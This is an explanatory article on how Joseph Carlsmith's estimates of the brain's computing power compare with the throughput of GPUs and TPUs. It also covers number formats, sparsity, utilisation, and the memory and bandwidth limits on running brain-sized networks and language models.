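# How estimates of the brain's computing power compare with AI chips and the cost of running language models

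## What is being compared, and where does the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s come from?

An estimate of the human brain's computing power is a figure for how much arithmetic per second would let a computer do what a brain does. The mathematician John von Neumann made an early one in 1958, and some later writers, notably the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, used theirs to forecast when machines would match people. When an estimate is in the same unit as a chip's speed, the ratio between them seems to bear on how soon human-level AI could arrive and how much hardware it would need.

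In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith surveyed estimates from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. The highest was for a simulation down to single molecules. He then worked out his own range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of which is ten thousand times the bottom. A claim that a machine "matches the brain" therefore means little unless its author says which figure it is based on.

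### Units and terms

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation, with significant digits and an exponent. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the rate at which a machine does it. A job of 10^15 FLOP takes one second on a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and about seventeen minutes on one that runs at 10^12 FLOP/s.

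A standard FLOP uses 32 bits for each number, half precision uses 16, and some hardware uses fewer. Shorter numbers generally let the same chip do more operations per second, so a stated speed is incomplete without the number format. This is also true of the brain figure. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be adequate, because estimates of how finely a connection's strength or a cell's voltage can vary run from a fraction of a bit to about 7 bits.

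Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs). A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters by running the network on many examples and correcting it, and inference runs the trained network. Training a network takes far more computation than running it once. For example, ResNet-152, an image classifier that Carlsmith uses as an illustration, needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Carlsmith's brain figures are for inference. They estimate the computation needed to run a machine that already has the right software, with an allowance for the learning a brain does as it goes along, but exclude the computation needed to produce such a machine.

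A language model is a neural network that processes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The computation needed for each token depends mostly on how many parameters the model uses for that token. These are called active parameters, and they may be a small fraction of the total.

### The sum

Neurons, the brain's main signalling cells, communicate largely through spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A spike travels along a cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other cells. When it arrives at a synapse, it slightly raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving cell also spikes.

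Carlsmith's mechanistic method is to count these events and multiply the total by the arithmetic needed to reproduce the effect of each. He stops at signals between cells and ignores most of the chemistry inside them. He argues that whatever happens inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the neuron sends, so a model that gets every cell's signalling right can leave out the rest.

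The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or roughly 10^11. Each forms roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15. The synapse count is less certain than the neuron count because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

How often a spike arrives at each synapse is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates were based on averages of 10 or 100. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average 0.16 spikes a second, and that a sustained average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrical recordings often show higher rates, but they may over-represent the busiest cells and miss many that are nearly silent. If the true average were 10, the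 top of the range would be ten times higher.

Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. At the low end, Carlsmith counts one FLOP for each. On the simplest view, a spike matters only because it changes the receiving cell's voltage by a set amount, which a computer can represent with a single addition. At the high end he counts 100 FLOP, which covers a published estimate of 40 for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds and leaves room for other complications. This gives the mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

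Modeling whether each neuron fires takes additional computation. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. The low figure covers a very simple rule applied every hundredth of a second. The high figure covers a classic set of equations for the currents across a neuron's membrane, which Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessarily detailed. With 10^11 neurons, the total is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

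| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| **Total from synapses** | **10^13 FLOP/s** | **10^17 FLOP/s** |
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| **Total from neurons** | **10^13 FLOP/s** | **10^17 FLOP/s** |

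Neurons account for as much of the estimated computation as synapses, even though there are a thousand or more synapses to every neuron. This is because the estimate counts a synapse's operations only when a spike arrives, once a second or less, but counts a neuron's operations at every time step of the model, which may be a thousand times a second or more.

The match between the two totals is also weaker confirmation than it looks. Carlsmith says in a note that he did not analyse the parts independently and then combine them. He started from one FLOP per spike and observed that multiplying by ten to a hundred would cover the other things he was considering. Strictly, the budgets for synapses, firing and learning should be added, which would give roughly 3×10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, but he thinks that sum would be misleadingly precise. He also thinks that other kinds of signalling in the brain,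 such as slow chemical messengers and signalling by glia (non-neuronal cells), do not change the total much.

The low and high ends of the synapse calculation differ by four orders of magnitude. One comes from the synapse count, one from the firing rate, and two from the number of FLOP assigned to each spike. Better counts of synapses and spikes could therefore remove at most two of the four. The rest depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour a working model needs to include.

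### How firm is the estimate?

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could do everything a brain can, if someone wrote suitable software for it. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. He acknowledges that these are rough, subjective probabilities. His training is in philosophy, and the more than 30 experts he consulted did not reach a consensus. He also suspects that how he came to interview them skewed the sample towards lower estimates.

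The experts disagreed partly about where the burden of proof lies. Some started from simple neuron models that have had some success and wanted a strong reason to add anything, while others started from the full biological complexity of a neuron and wanted a strong reason to leave anything out. Neuroscientists don't yet know enough to settle the disagreement. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Lack of computing power does not seem to have been the main obstacle, so the absence of such a simulation is better evidence of gaps in scientists' knowledge than of a need for more FLOP/s.

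The figure could be too low, mostly because it may leave out details that matter. Updating every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before any allowance for complexity. Neurons may also do much of their computing in their branching input fibres. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer artificial network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical cell, and running a network of that size for every neuron would take about 2×10^21 FLOP/s. Finer timing, learning that takes more computation, or higher counts of synapses and spikes would also raise the figure. But it could instead be too high. Large groups of neurons seem to carry much the same information, perhaps to protect against noise that digital chips do not have, so modelling each cell separately could be wasteful. Evolution was also constrained by space and energy and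 could never redesign the brain from scratch, so there may be more efficient ways of doing the same tasks. Carlsmith finds the case for lower numbers stronger than the case for higher ones, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is required.

Carlsmith also estimated the figure in other ways. One starts with software that already does part of what a brain does. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle case assumes that this kind of task uses 1% of the capacity of the visual cortex, which holds perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and that human-level performance would take a hundred times the classifier's computation. Scaled up to the whole brain, that gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls his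 own inputs "very made-up" and treats the result as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low. A similar estimate from neural networks that predict the firing of cells in the retina gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, and he trusts it even less.

The figure of 10^21 is close to a limit from physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information, and a computer operating at that minimum on the brain's 20 watts could do about 10^21 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. This isn't a strict ceiling on what it would take to match the brain, because nothing obliges the brain to work by operations that resemble FLOP. Still, several of the experts were confident that the real requirement lies well below it. (Carlsmith discusses an approach based on the brain's communication bandwidth only briefly.)

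### Enough, but not equivalent

The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's job. It is not a count of operations the brain performs as a chip does, nor the least that could do the job. Carlsmith compares this to a builder who wants to know whether they have enough bricks for a bridge across a river, and whose only example to study is an old bridge nearby. If the old bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but the builder can't tell from it the smallest number that would do.

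The brain's cells do not do floating-point arithmetic, so a FLOP/s figure for the brain is the computing speed another kind of machine would need to do the same work. Similarly, we can work out how many bricks it would take to carry the same load as a steel bridge. But asking how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear answer until the questioner explains what the comparison is for.

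Two examples show how much the budget can differ from anything one might call the brain's performance. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, while a computer does it in one FLOP. And if an engineer who did not understand a modern GPU applied the mechanistic method to it, counting one FLOP for each of its 2×10^10 transistors at each of its 10^9 clock ticks per second, the estimate would be 2×10^19 FLOP/s. That is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 FLOP/s that the chip in Carlsmith's example actually delivers. The method may not overestimate for the brain, however, since a count made at the wrong level of detail could also miss something essential.

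Some of the spread in the literature also comes from estimates having different purposes. According to *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 the computing power needed to emulate a brain, which means copying its inner workings. They arrived at 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible. Drexler's 2018 estimate was below 10^15 FLOP/s, based on comparing AI systems on narrow tasks with the neural activity behind similar tasks. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures are for a copy of the brain and Drexler's is for a substitute, so they are not rival measurements of one quantity.

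Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would suffice for any cognitive task that a human brain can do, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. A machine would only have to match the brain's inputs and outputs, and the estimate does not cover whether it would be conscious.

He also assumes that the machine has enough memory, and enough bandwidth between memory and the arithmetic units, to use all of its FLOP/s without significant overheads. Real computers often fall short of this, so he warns against drawing conclusions about particular machines directly from his figures. When he wrote, the estimates he found most plausible already fell within the range of existing hardware, from a $10,000 GPU to the Fugaku supercomputer. He did not infer that human-level AI was near, since someone would still have to create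 the software, and he left open how hard that would be.

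## How many brains' worth of FLOP/s does one chip deliver?

Carlsmith compared his range with two machines that existed in 2020. The V100, an NVIDIA GPU, delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s and sold for about $10,000. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, delivered about 4×10^17 FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion. If the brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s, a V100 had a tenth of a brain's computing power and Fugaku had that of 400 brains. Those figures rise to ten brains and 40,000 brains if the work takes only 10^13 FLOP/s, and fall to a thousandth of a brain and four brains if it takes 10^17.

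On these figures, the V100 offered 25 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as Fugaku. Part of the gap exists because the $1 billion Carlsmith cites for Fugaku is a six-year budget that also paid for developing the technology. Another part exists because supercomputer ratings are normally for 64-bit numbers, while the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s is for 16-bit numbers, which take much less circuitry to multiply.

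Differences of this second kind have grown since. NVIDIA's newest GPU, Rubin, has official ratings from 3.3×10^13 FLOP/s for 64-bit numbers to 5×10^16 for 4-bit numbers, a factor of 1,500. The brain estimates span a factor of 10,000, so the number of brains a chip is worth depends heavily on both the brain estimate and the chip rating used.

### Chips since 2020

The table below gives peak rates for dense arithmetic, in which a chip carries out every multiplication, including those by zero. The V100's rate is Carlsmith's round figure, and the A100's comes from NVIDIA (2022), which introduced the H100. The H100's rates are half those NVIDIA now advertises, which assume that the chip skips half the work. Rubin's rates are those NVIDIA marks as dense. The rate for Blackwell, the generation between the H100 and Rubin, is calculated from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer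 at CES*, which puts Rubin's 4-bit training rate at 3.5 times Blackwell's.

TPUs are Google's own accelerators. The rates for three of them come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and the rate for the older v4 comes from Wccftech's *Google Next-Gen Ironwood TPU Superpod* (2025). *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives only 4-bit rates for that generation. The 8-bit rate for the TPU 8i is therefore calculated from heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, which reports 11.6×10^18 FLOP/s for 1,152 chips, by dividing that total by the number of chips.

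| Chip | Number format | Dense peak (FLOP/s) | Brains at 10^13 | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 16-bit | 10^14 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 16-bit | 3.1×10^14 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 16-bit | 9.9×10^14 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 8-bit | 2.0×10^15 | 200 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 4-bit | 1.0×10^16 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
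| NVIDIA Rubin | 16-bit | 4.0×10^15 | 400 | 4.0 | 0.04 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 8-bit | 1.75×10^16 | 1,750 | 17.5 | 0.18 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4-bit | 3.5×10^16 | 3,500 | 35 | 0.35 |
| Google TPU v4 | 16-bit | 2.8×10^14 | 28 | 0.28 | 0.003 |
| Google TPU v5p | 16-bit | 4.6×10^14 | 46 | 0.46 | 0.005 |
| Google TPU v6e | 16-bit | 9.2×10^14 | 92 | 0.92 | 0.009 |
| Google Ironwood | 16-bit | 2.3×10^15 | 230 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
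| Google Ironwood | 8-bit | 4.6×10^15 | 460 | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| Google TPU 8i | 8-bit | 1.0×10^16 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Google TPU 8i | 4-bit | 1.0×10^16 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Google TPU 8t | 4-bit | 1.3×10^16 | 1,300 | 13 | 0.13 |

Ironwood is the newest TPU that is generally available to rent. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the whole eighth generation as "coming soon", including a TPU 8i Max with twice the computing power of the 8i.

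The H100 is the easiest chip to compare with the brain, because its dense 16-bit rate is almost exactly 10^15 FLOP/s. One H100 therefore equals 100 brains if the brain estimate is 10^13 FLOP/s, one brain if it is 10^15, and a hundredth of a brain if it is 10^17. Writers who say that a single GPU now matches the brain usually assume the middle estimate. The blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, for example, assumes 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and concludes that the brain's performance is on par with an H100's. No chip in the table reaches 10^17 FLOP/s in any format, though three Rubin GPUs together would at 4 bits.

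An H100-equivalent, a unit for adding up chips of different kinds, is the amount of hardware that matches the throughput of one H100. A total in H100-equivalents depends on the number format, just as a total in brains does. In 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 is about a third of an H100-equivalent, Ironwood is 2.3 and Rubin is 4. In 8-bit arithmetic, Ironwood is still 2.3, but Rubin is nearly 9. The H100 has no 4-bit format, so other chips' 4-bit rates can't be compared with an H100 rate in the same format.

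The meaning of "one chip" has changed, and part of the growth in the table comes from putting more silicon into one package. An H100 has one large piece of silicon for computing, with stacks of memory beside it. NVIDIA counts 12 chips in a Rubin GPU, eight of them memory stacks.

### Number formats and sparsity

8-bit numbers are less precise than 16-bit numbers, but the H100 can store twice as many of them in the same memory and multiply them twice as fast. NVIDIA's 8-bit format uses one bit for the sign and splits the other seven between the exponent, which sets the scale, and the significant digits. One version has four bits for the exponent and three for the digits, and another has five and two.

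However, the gain is not always a factor of two. Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of the TPU 8t's matrix units, but the 8i seems to be no faster at 4 bits than at 8. Doubling or halving a chip's rate in one format is therefore not a safe way to get its rate in another.

NVIDIA's listed speeds for the H100 can also cause confusion because they assume sparsity. Sparsity here means that engineers have set half of a network's parameters to zero in a regular pattern, so that the chip can skip those multiplications. NVIDIA counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them and calls the result "effective" teraFLOP/s. It lists 3,958 teraFLOP/s (3.958×10^15 FLOP/s) for 8-bit numbers and 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, each with an asterisk. In an earlier data sheet, NVIDIA (2024) explained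 that the rates with an asterisk are half as high without sparsity. The H100 therefore carries out at most 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits and about 990 at 16 bits.

The H100's 16-bit rate with sparsity and its 8-bit rate without it are both 1,979 teraFLOP/s, which makes mistakes easy. A commenter on the clock-speed post tried to work out how many multiplying units the chip has. He halved 1,979 teraFLOP/s once, divided by the clock speed and got about 564,000. He should have halved it twice, once to remove the effect of sparsity and once because chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. That gives about 282,000.

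The dense rate is the right one to compare with a brain. Carlsmith's estimate already excludes synapses where no spike arrives, so comparing it with a rate that includes skipped work would count the same saving twice.

Rubin's sparse 4-bit rate of 5×10^16 FLOP/s is 1.4 times its dense rate of 3.5×10^16, not double. Tom's Hardware repeats NVIDIA's claims that the sparse rate is five times Blackwell's and that the dense rate is 3.5 times Blackwell's. Both multiples imply 10^16 FLOP/s for Blackwell, so one of them seems to compare a sparse figure with a dense one.

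Other comparisons mix number formats. When Google introduced Ironwood, it claimed that a full installation of 9,216 chips had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's most powerful supercomputer. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* (2025) pointed out that Google's figure was for 8-bit numbers and El Capitan's was for 64-bit numbers. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs is rated at 3.6×10^18 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and sparsity, about twice El Capitan's 1.7×10^18, but it delivers only 2.4×10^15 with 64-bit numbers, about one seven-hundredth of El Capitan's rate.

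Carlsmith doubts that a brain's work requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s, and whether a data centre exceeds that figure can also depend on the number format. NVIDIA describes one with 40,000 Rubin GPUs that would deliver 1.6×10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 7×10^20 at 8 bits and 1.4×10^21 at 4 bits, so it would exceed the figure only at 4 bits.

Some 8-bit rates are not FLOP/s, because they count operations on integers. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point format but can do 6.2×10^14 operations a second on 8-bit integers. The difference between integer and floating-point rates probably also explains why sources disagree about the TPU v5p. Google Cloud lists it at 459 teraFLOP/s for both 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point numbers, while StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU* lists 918 in a column that combines 8-bit integers with 8-bit floating-point numbers. The distinction may not matter much for a brain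 model, since a computer could store a synapse's strength as an integer. In that case, it would be fair to use the older chips' integer rates.

### How much of the growth comes from shorter numbers?

Peak throughput per GPU grew about 350-fold from the V100 (10^14 FLOP/s) to Rubin (3.5×10^16 FLOP/s). Throughput at 16-bit precision grew 40-fold, and moving from 16 bits to 4 supplied the remaining factor of nearly nine. Lower precision accounts for a little over a third of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

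NVIDIA published a similar breakdown for a single generation. It put the H100's peak at about six times the A100's, and attributed this to 22% more processing cores, matrix units that do twice as much per clock cycle, a clock about 1.3 times as fast, and another doubling from the new 8-bit format. Without the new format, the gain is a little over threefold. From Google's TPU v4 to Ironwood, the increase is about eightfold at 16 bits. Wccftech reported a more than 16-fold increase, but it compared the TPU v4's 16-bit rate with Ironwood's 8-bit rate.

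Growth in throughput also depends on the precision used. Between the H100 and Rubin, throughput rose about nine-fold at 8 bits, four-fold at 16 bits and two-fold for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. For ordinary 64-bit arithmetic it fell slightly, from 34 to 33 teraFLOP/s. NVIDIA has mainly improved the formats that neural networks use. Progress towards the brain's computing power therefore looks much faster in 4-bit operations than in the 32-bit operations that Carlsmith calls standard.

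### What precision does a synapse need?

If a synapse needs only a few bits, a chip's 8-bit and 4-bit rates are the relevant ones, and the growth in FLOP/s from using shorter numbers counts as real growth in this comparison. Most of the research that Carlsmith collected suggests that a few bits are enough. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Lahiri and Ganguli noted in 2013 that a synapse may have as few as two distinguishable strengths, or one bit, though they also cited work that suggests finer gradations. For a cell's voltage, Koch judged in 1999 that noise limits the resolution to about one part in a hundred, or between 6 and 7 bits.

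A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, too few to represent 26 strengths, while an 8-bit number can take up to 256. Eight bits are therefore enough for all of these estimates, and four are enough for some. The receiving cell's voltage is the sum of many small contributions, and rounding to very few bits could erase the smallest ones. The H100's matrix units avoid this problem by multiplying 8-bit numbers but keeping the running total in 16 or 32 bits.

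Carlsmith guessed 8 bits for the simplest model of a synapse and did not specify a precision for the rest of his calculation. The more elaborate models behind the 10^17 estimate work through many small time steps, over which rounding errors can build up, so they may well need higher precision. If so, the lower brain estimates should be compared with a chip's 8-bit rate and the highest with its 32-bit rate, which widens the spread further. A Rubin GPU would deliver 1,750 brains' worth of FLOP/s on the first comparison and, at its ordinary 32-bit rate of 1.3×10^14 FLOP/s, about a thousandth of a brain's worth on the second.

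### Peak throughput and what a chip achieves

The high rates in the table apply only to multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers). Accelerators have special units for this, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. An H100 is much slower outside those units. NVIDIA's preliminary figures were 1,000 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit matrix multiplication and 120 teraFLOP/s for other 16-bit arithmetic. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, so AI developers can use the fast units most of the time.

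A simulated brain might not be so well suited to matrix multiplication. Half of Carlsmith's estimate is for working out whether each neuron fires, and at the high end this means solving a separate set of equations for every cell. At 16 bits and full speed, 100 H100s could do 10^17 FLOP/s of matrix multiplication. The same amount of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would take about 1,500 H100s, at 67 teraFLOP/s each.

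Synapses are also hard to simulate efficiently, because spikes arrive irregularly and the chip's hardware for skipping zeros works only on regular patterns. A program that instead updated every synapse each millisecond would perform a thousand to ten thousand times as many updates as one that responded only to spikes. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem and notes that some new chip designs aim to avoid multiplying by zero. A commenter on the clock-speed post guessed that chips with full support for irregular sparsity would run spiking networks 100 times faster, but gave no measurements.

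Both problems would arise for a machine that copied how the brain works, but not for an AI system that did the same tasks by multiplying large matrices.

Even matrix multiplication comes close to a chip's peak only when the matrices are large. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* reports that any matrix multiplication on an A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds because of delays in starting the job and fetching data. Multiplying two 100 by 100 matrices takes about two million operations, so the chip delivers at most about 4×10^11 FLOP/s, or 0.14% of its peak. According to the post, a multiplication that comes close to the peak takes at least about 100 microseconds. In that time an A100 can do about 3×10^10 operations, enough to multiply two matrices of roughly 2,500 by 2,500.

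Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak throughput that a real workload achieves. It falls below 100% when the matrix units have to wait for data from memory, for other chips or for the smaller calculations between multiplications. Gupta and Mugazambi describe changes to the TPU 8t that let it do those smaller calculations during the multiplications. According to Google Cloud, chips in a long training run also lose time to hardware resets and to saving copies of the work so far.

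At 30% utilisation, an H100 delivers 3×10^14 FLOP/s, equivalent to 30 brains if a brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, 0.3 of a brain at 10^15, or 0.003 at 10^17. Matching a brain at 10^15 therefore takes between three and four H100s, rather than one based on the data sheet's peak rate, and matching a brain at 10^17 takes about 330. The achieved rate is also the fairer one to use because Carlsmith's brain figures are based on neurons' average firing rate, not their maximum. Using 30% instead of full utilisation changes the result by about half an order of magnitude, much less than the choice of brain estimate does.

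### Counting a chip as Carlsmith counts a brain

In Carlsmith's transistor example, a naive engineer overestimates a GPU's speed by a factor of 200,000 by assuming that each transistor performs one FLOP per clock cycle. The newer H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at about 1.755 billion clock cycles per second, so the same assumption gives 1.4×10^20 FLOP/s, about 140,000 times the chip's dense 16-bit rate.

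But counting parts can also give the right answer. The H100 has 16,896 units for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and each can do one multiplication and one addition per tick. At the chip's clock speed, that makes 5.9×10^13 FLOP/s, close to the 6×10^13 in NVIDIA's preliminary specifications. This method requires knowing which parts do arithmetic, and the engineer in Carlsmith's example fails because he doesn't.

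Neuroscientists might not be able to find out by studying such a machine, either. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and change anything in it, so they had far more access than neuroscientists have to a living brain. Their analysis found structure in the data but, as Carlsmith recounts, did not meaningfully explain how the processor handles information.

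Nothing shows that the mechanistic range is too high by anywhere near a factor of 100,000, but it could be if counting spikes through synapses were like counting transistor switches in a GPU. A brain's work would then take about 10^10 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, and one H100 would match 100,000 brains. However, adding two numbers on a digital chip takes a great many transistors, each either on or off, while a synapse's effect on a voltage is already much closer to an addition.

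An estimate of the chip's computing power could also be too low. An engineer who counted only the signals between an H100's parts, as Carlsmith does with cells, might count just the data that passes between the processor and its memory, which is at most 3.35×10^12 bytes a second. At one FLOP per byte, the estimate would be about 300 times too low, because the processor can use each number many times after fetching it. The mechanistic method would similarly underestimate the brain's computing power if neurons did most of their computing internally.

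## Do memory, bandwidth and power change the answer?

A chip can do arithmetic only on numbers that have reached its arithmetic units. Carlsmith's range is based on the assumption that memory keeps up, although he thinks FLOP/s is often not what limits a machine in AI and brain modelling. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich whose synapse strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes (10^16 bytes). Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

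Memory capacity is the number of bytes (8 bits each) a chip can hold ready for use. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the chip can move between this memory and its arithmetic units. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it fetches.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes (8×10^10 bytes) of memory and a memory bandwidth of 3.35×10^12 bytes a second. To keep its arithmetic units busy at their dense 8-bit rate of 2.0×10^15 FLOP/s, a program must perform about 590 operations on each byte it reads from memory. A program that performs two operations per byte uses about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, and faster arithmetic units would not speed it up.

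A commenter on the blog post *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* says the mismatch arises because a flat chip's computing power grows with its area, while the number of connections that carry data in and out grows only with the length of its edge.

### A network with as many connections as the brain

A network with 10^14 synapses, the low end of Carlsmith's count, would need 100 terabytes to store the strength of each synapse (its weight) in one byte. That would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s.

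People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so suppose also that the network goes through all its weights ten times a second. The chips then have to read 10^15 bytes a second, which takes the bandwidth of about 300 H100s. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per pass, which comes to 2×10^15 FLOP/s. That is twice the middle estimate for the brain, and a single H100 can do that much arithmetic.

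Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 2.2×10^13 bytes a second.

| | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity (bytes) | 8.0×10^10 | 2.9×10^11 |
| Memory bandwidth (bytes per second) | 3.35×10^12 | 2.2×10^13 |
| Dense 8-bit peak (FLOP/s) | 2.0×10^15 | 1.75×10^16 |
| Operations per byte needed for full speed | 590 | 800 |
| Chips to store 10^14 one-byte weights | 1,250 | 350 |
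| Chips to read them ten times a second | 300 | 45 |
| Chips to do the arithmetic | 1 | 0.11 |

About five racks of 72 Rubin GPUs could hold the network. But Rubin has even less memory relative to its computing power than the H100, because its 8-bit throughput is nearly nine times as high and its memory only 3.6 times as large. Storing the weights takes about 3,000 times as many Rubin GPUs as doing the arithmetic, compared with 1,250 times as many for H100s.

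In this example, memory capacity is a tighter limit than bandwidth. An H100 can read its whole memory about 42 times a second, so the 1,250 chips that hold the weights have enough bandwidth for ten passes a second. Updating every synapse each millisecond would make bandwidth the tighter limit and require about 30,000 H100s.

One byte per synapse may be too little, because the computer also has to store which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or nearly five more bytes, though an engineer could use shorter addresses for nearby cells. With 10^15 synapses, every chip count in the table would be ten times higher. But some of the research Carlsmith collected suggests that a synapse stores only one bit. A program could also save bandwidth by reading only the synapses where a spike arrives. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, it would need the bandwidth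 of 3 to 30 H100s, but it would still need the same amount of storage.

### Sharing the weights

Language models are much smaller than this network, but they run into the same limits. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* works through a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit parameters, which needs at least 20 H100s to hold it. Producing one token takes about 3.2×10^12 operations, or 0.05 milliseconds of the chips' time. Reading all the parameters takes 27 milliseconds, so utilisation is about 0.2%. (The example assumes 3×10^15 FLOP/s per H100. At the true dense rate, utilisation is 0.3%.)

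A single user's text cannot fill the idle time, because each token depends on the ones before it and so the model has to generate them one at a time. But when many people are using the model, the chips can fetch a parameter once and apply it to everyone's next token, which is called batching. In the same example, a batch of 100 users raises utilisation to as much as 20%, though overheads would keep a real system well below that. The gains eventually level off, because the chips also have to read a separate record of each user's text so far.

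Batching favours large providers. If each user is online for ten minutes a day, a service needs about 144,000 users to have 1,000 online at any moment. A commenter on the post quotes SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, as reporting that OpenAI regularly processed batches of more than 4,000 on its clusters.

A brain-sized network could share its weights in the same way. The 1,250 H100s that hold one set of weights could do the arithmetic for up to 1,250 copies of the network, each working on something different. Each copy would need its own record of what every neuron is doing, which takes 86 gigabytes at one byte per neuron. That is about one more H100 per copy, for a total of about two. Memory therefore makes a single copy expensive to run, but adds much less to the cost per copy when a thousand run at once.

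This works only while the copies have the same weights. If each copy learned from its own experience, as people do, their weights would diverge, and each copy would need its own 100 terabytes unless the changes were small enough to store separately.

### How much does the brain's work need to store?

Jacob Cannell, who has written about the brain's efficiency, holds that a GPU roughly matches the brain in nominal FLOP/s but has about a thousand times less memory and bandwidth. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes his explanation. GPUs of about 2022 could do up to 10^15 low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second, while earlier processors could fetch data about as fast as they could calculate. In a brain, a synapse both stores a connection strength and applies it, so the strength doesn't have to be fetched from elsewhere.

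Cannell concludes that a brain-sized network needs about 1,000 GPUs, which could run about 1,000 instances of the same mind at the brain's speed. In his view, a million GPUs would run more instances but would not make any of them think faster. His figures are close to those for H100s in the table.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks the memory a machine needs should be measured by the information a brain has learned, after compression, and not by counting synapses. He estimated this information at no more than about 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which is a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

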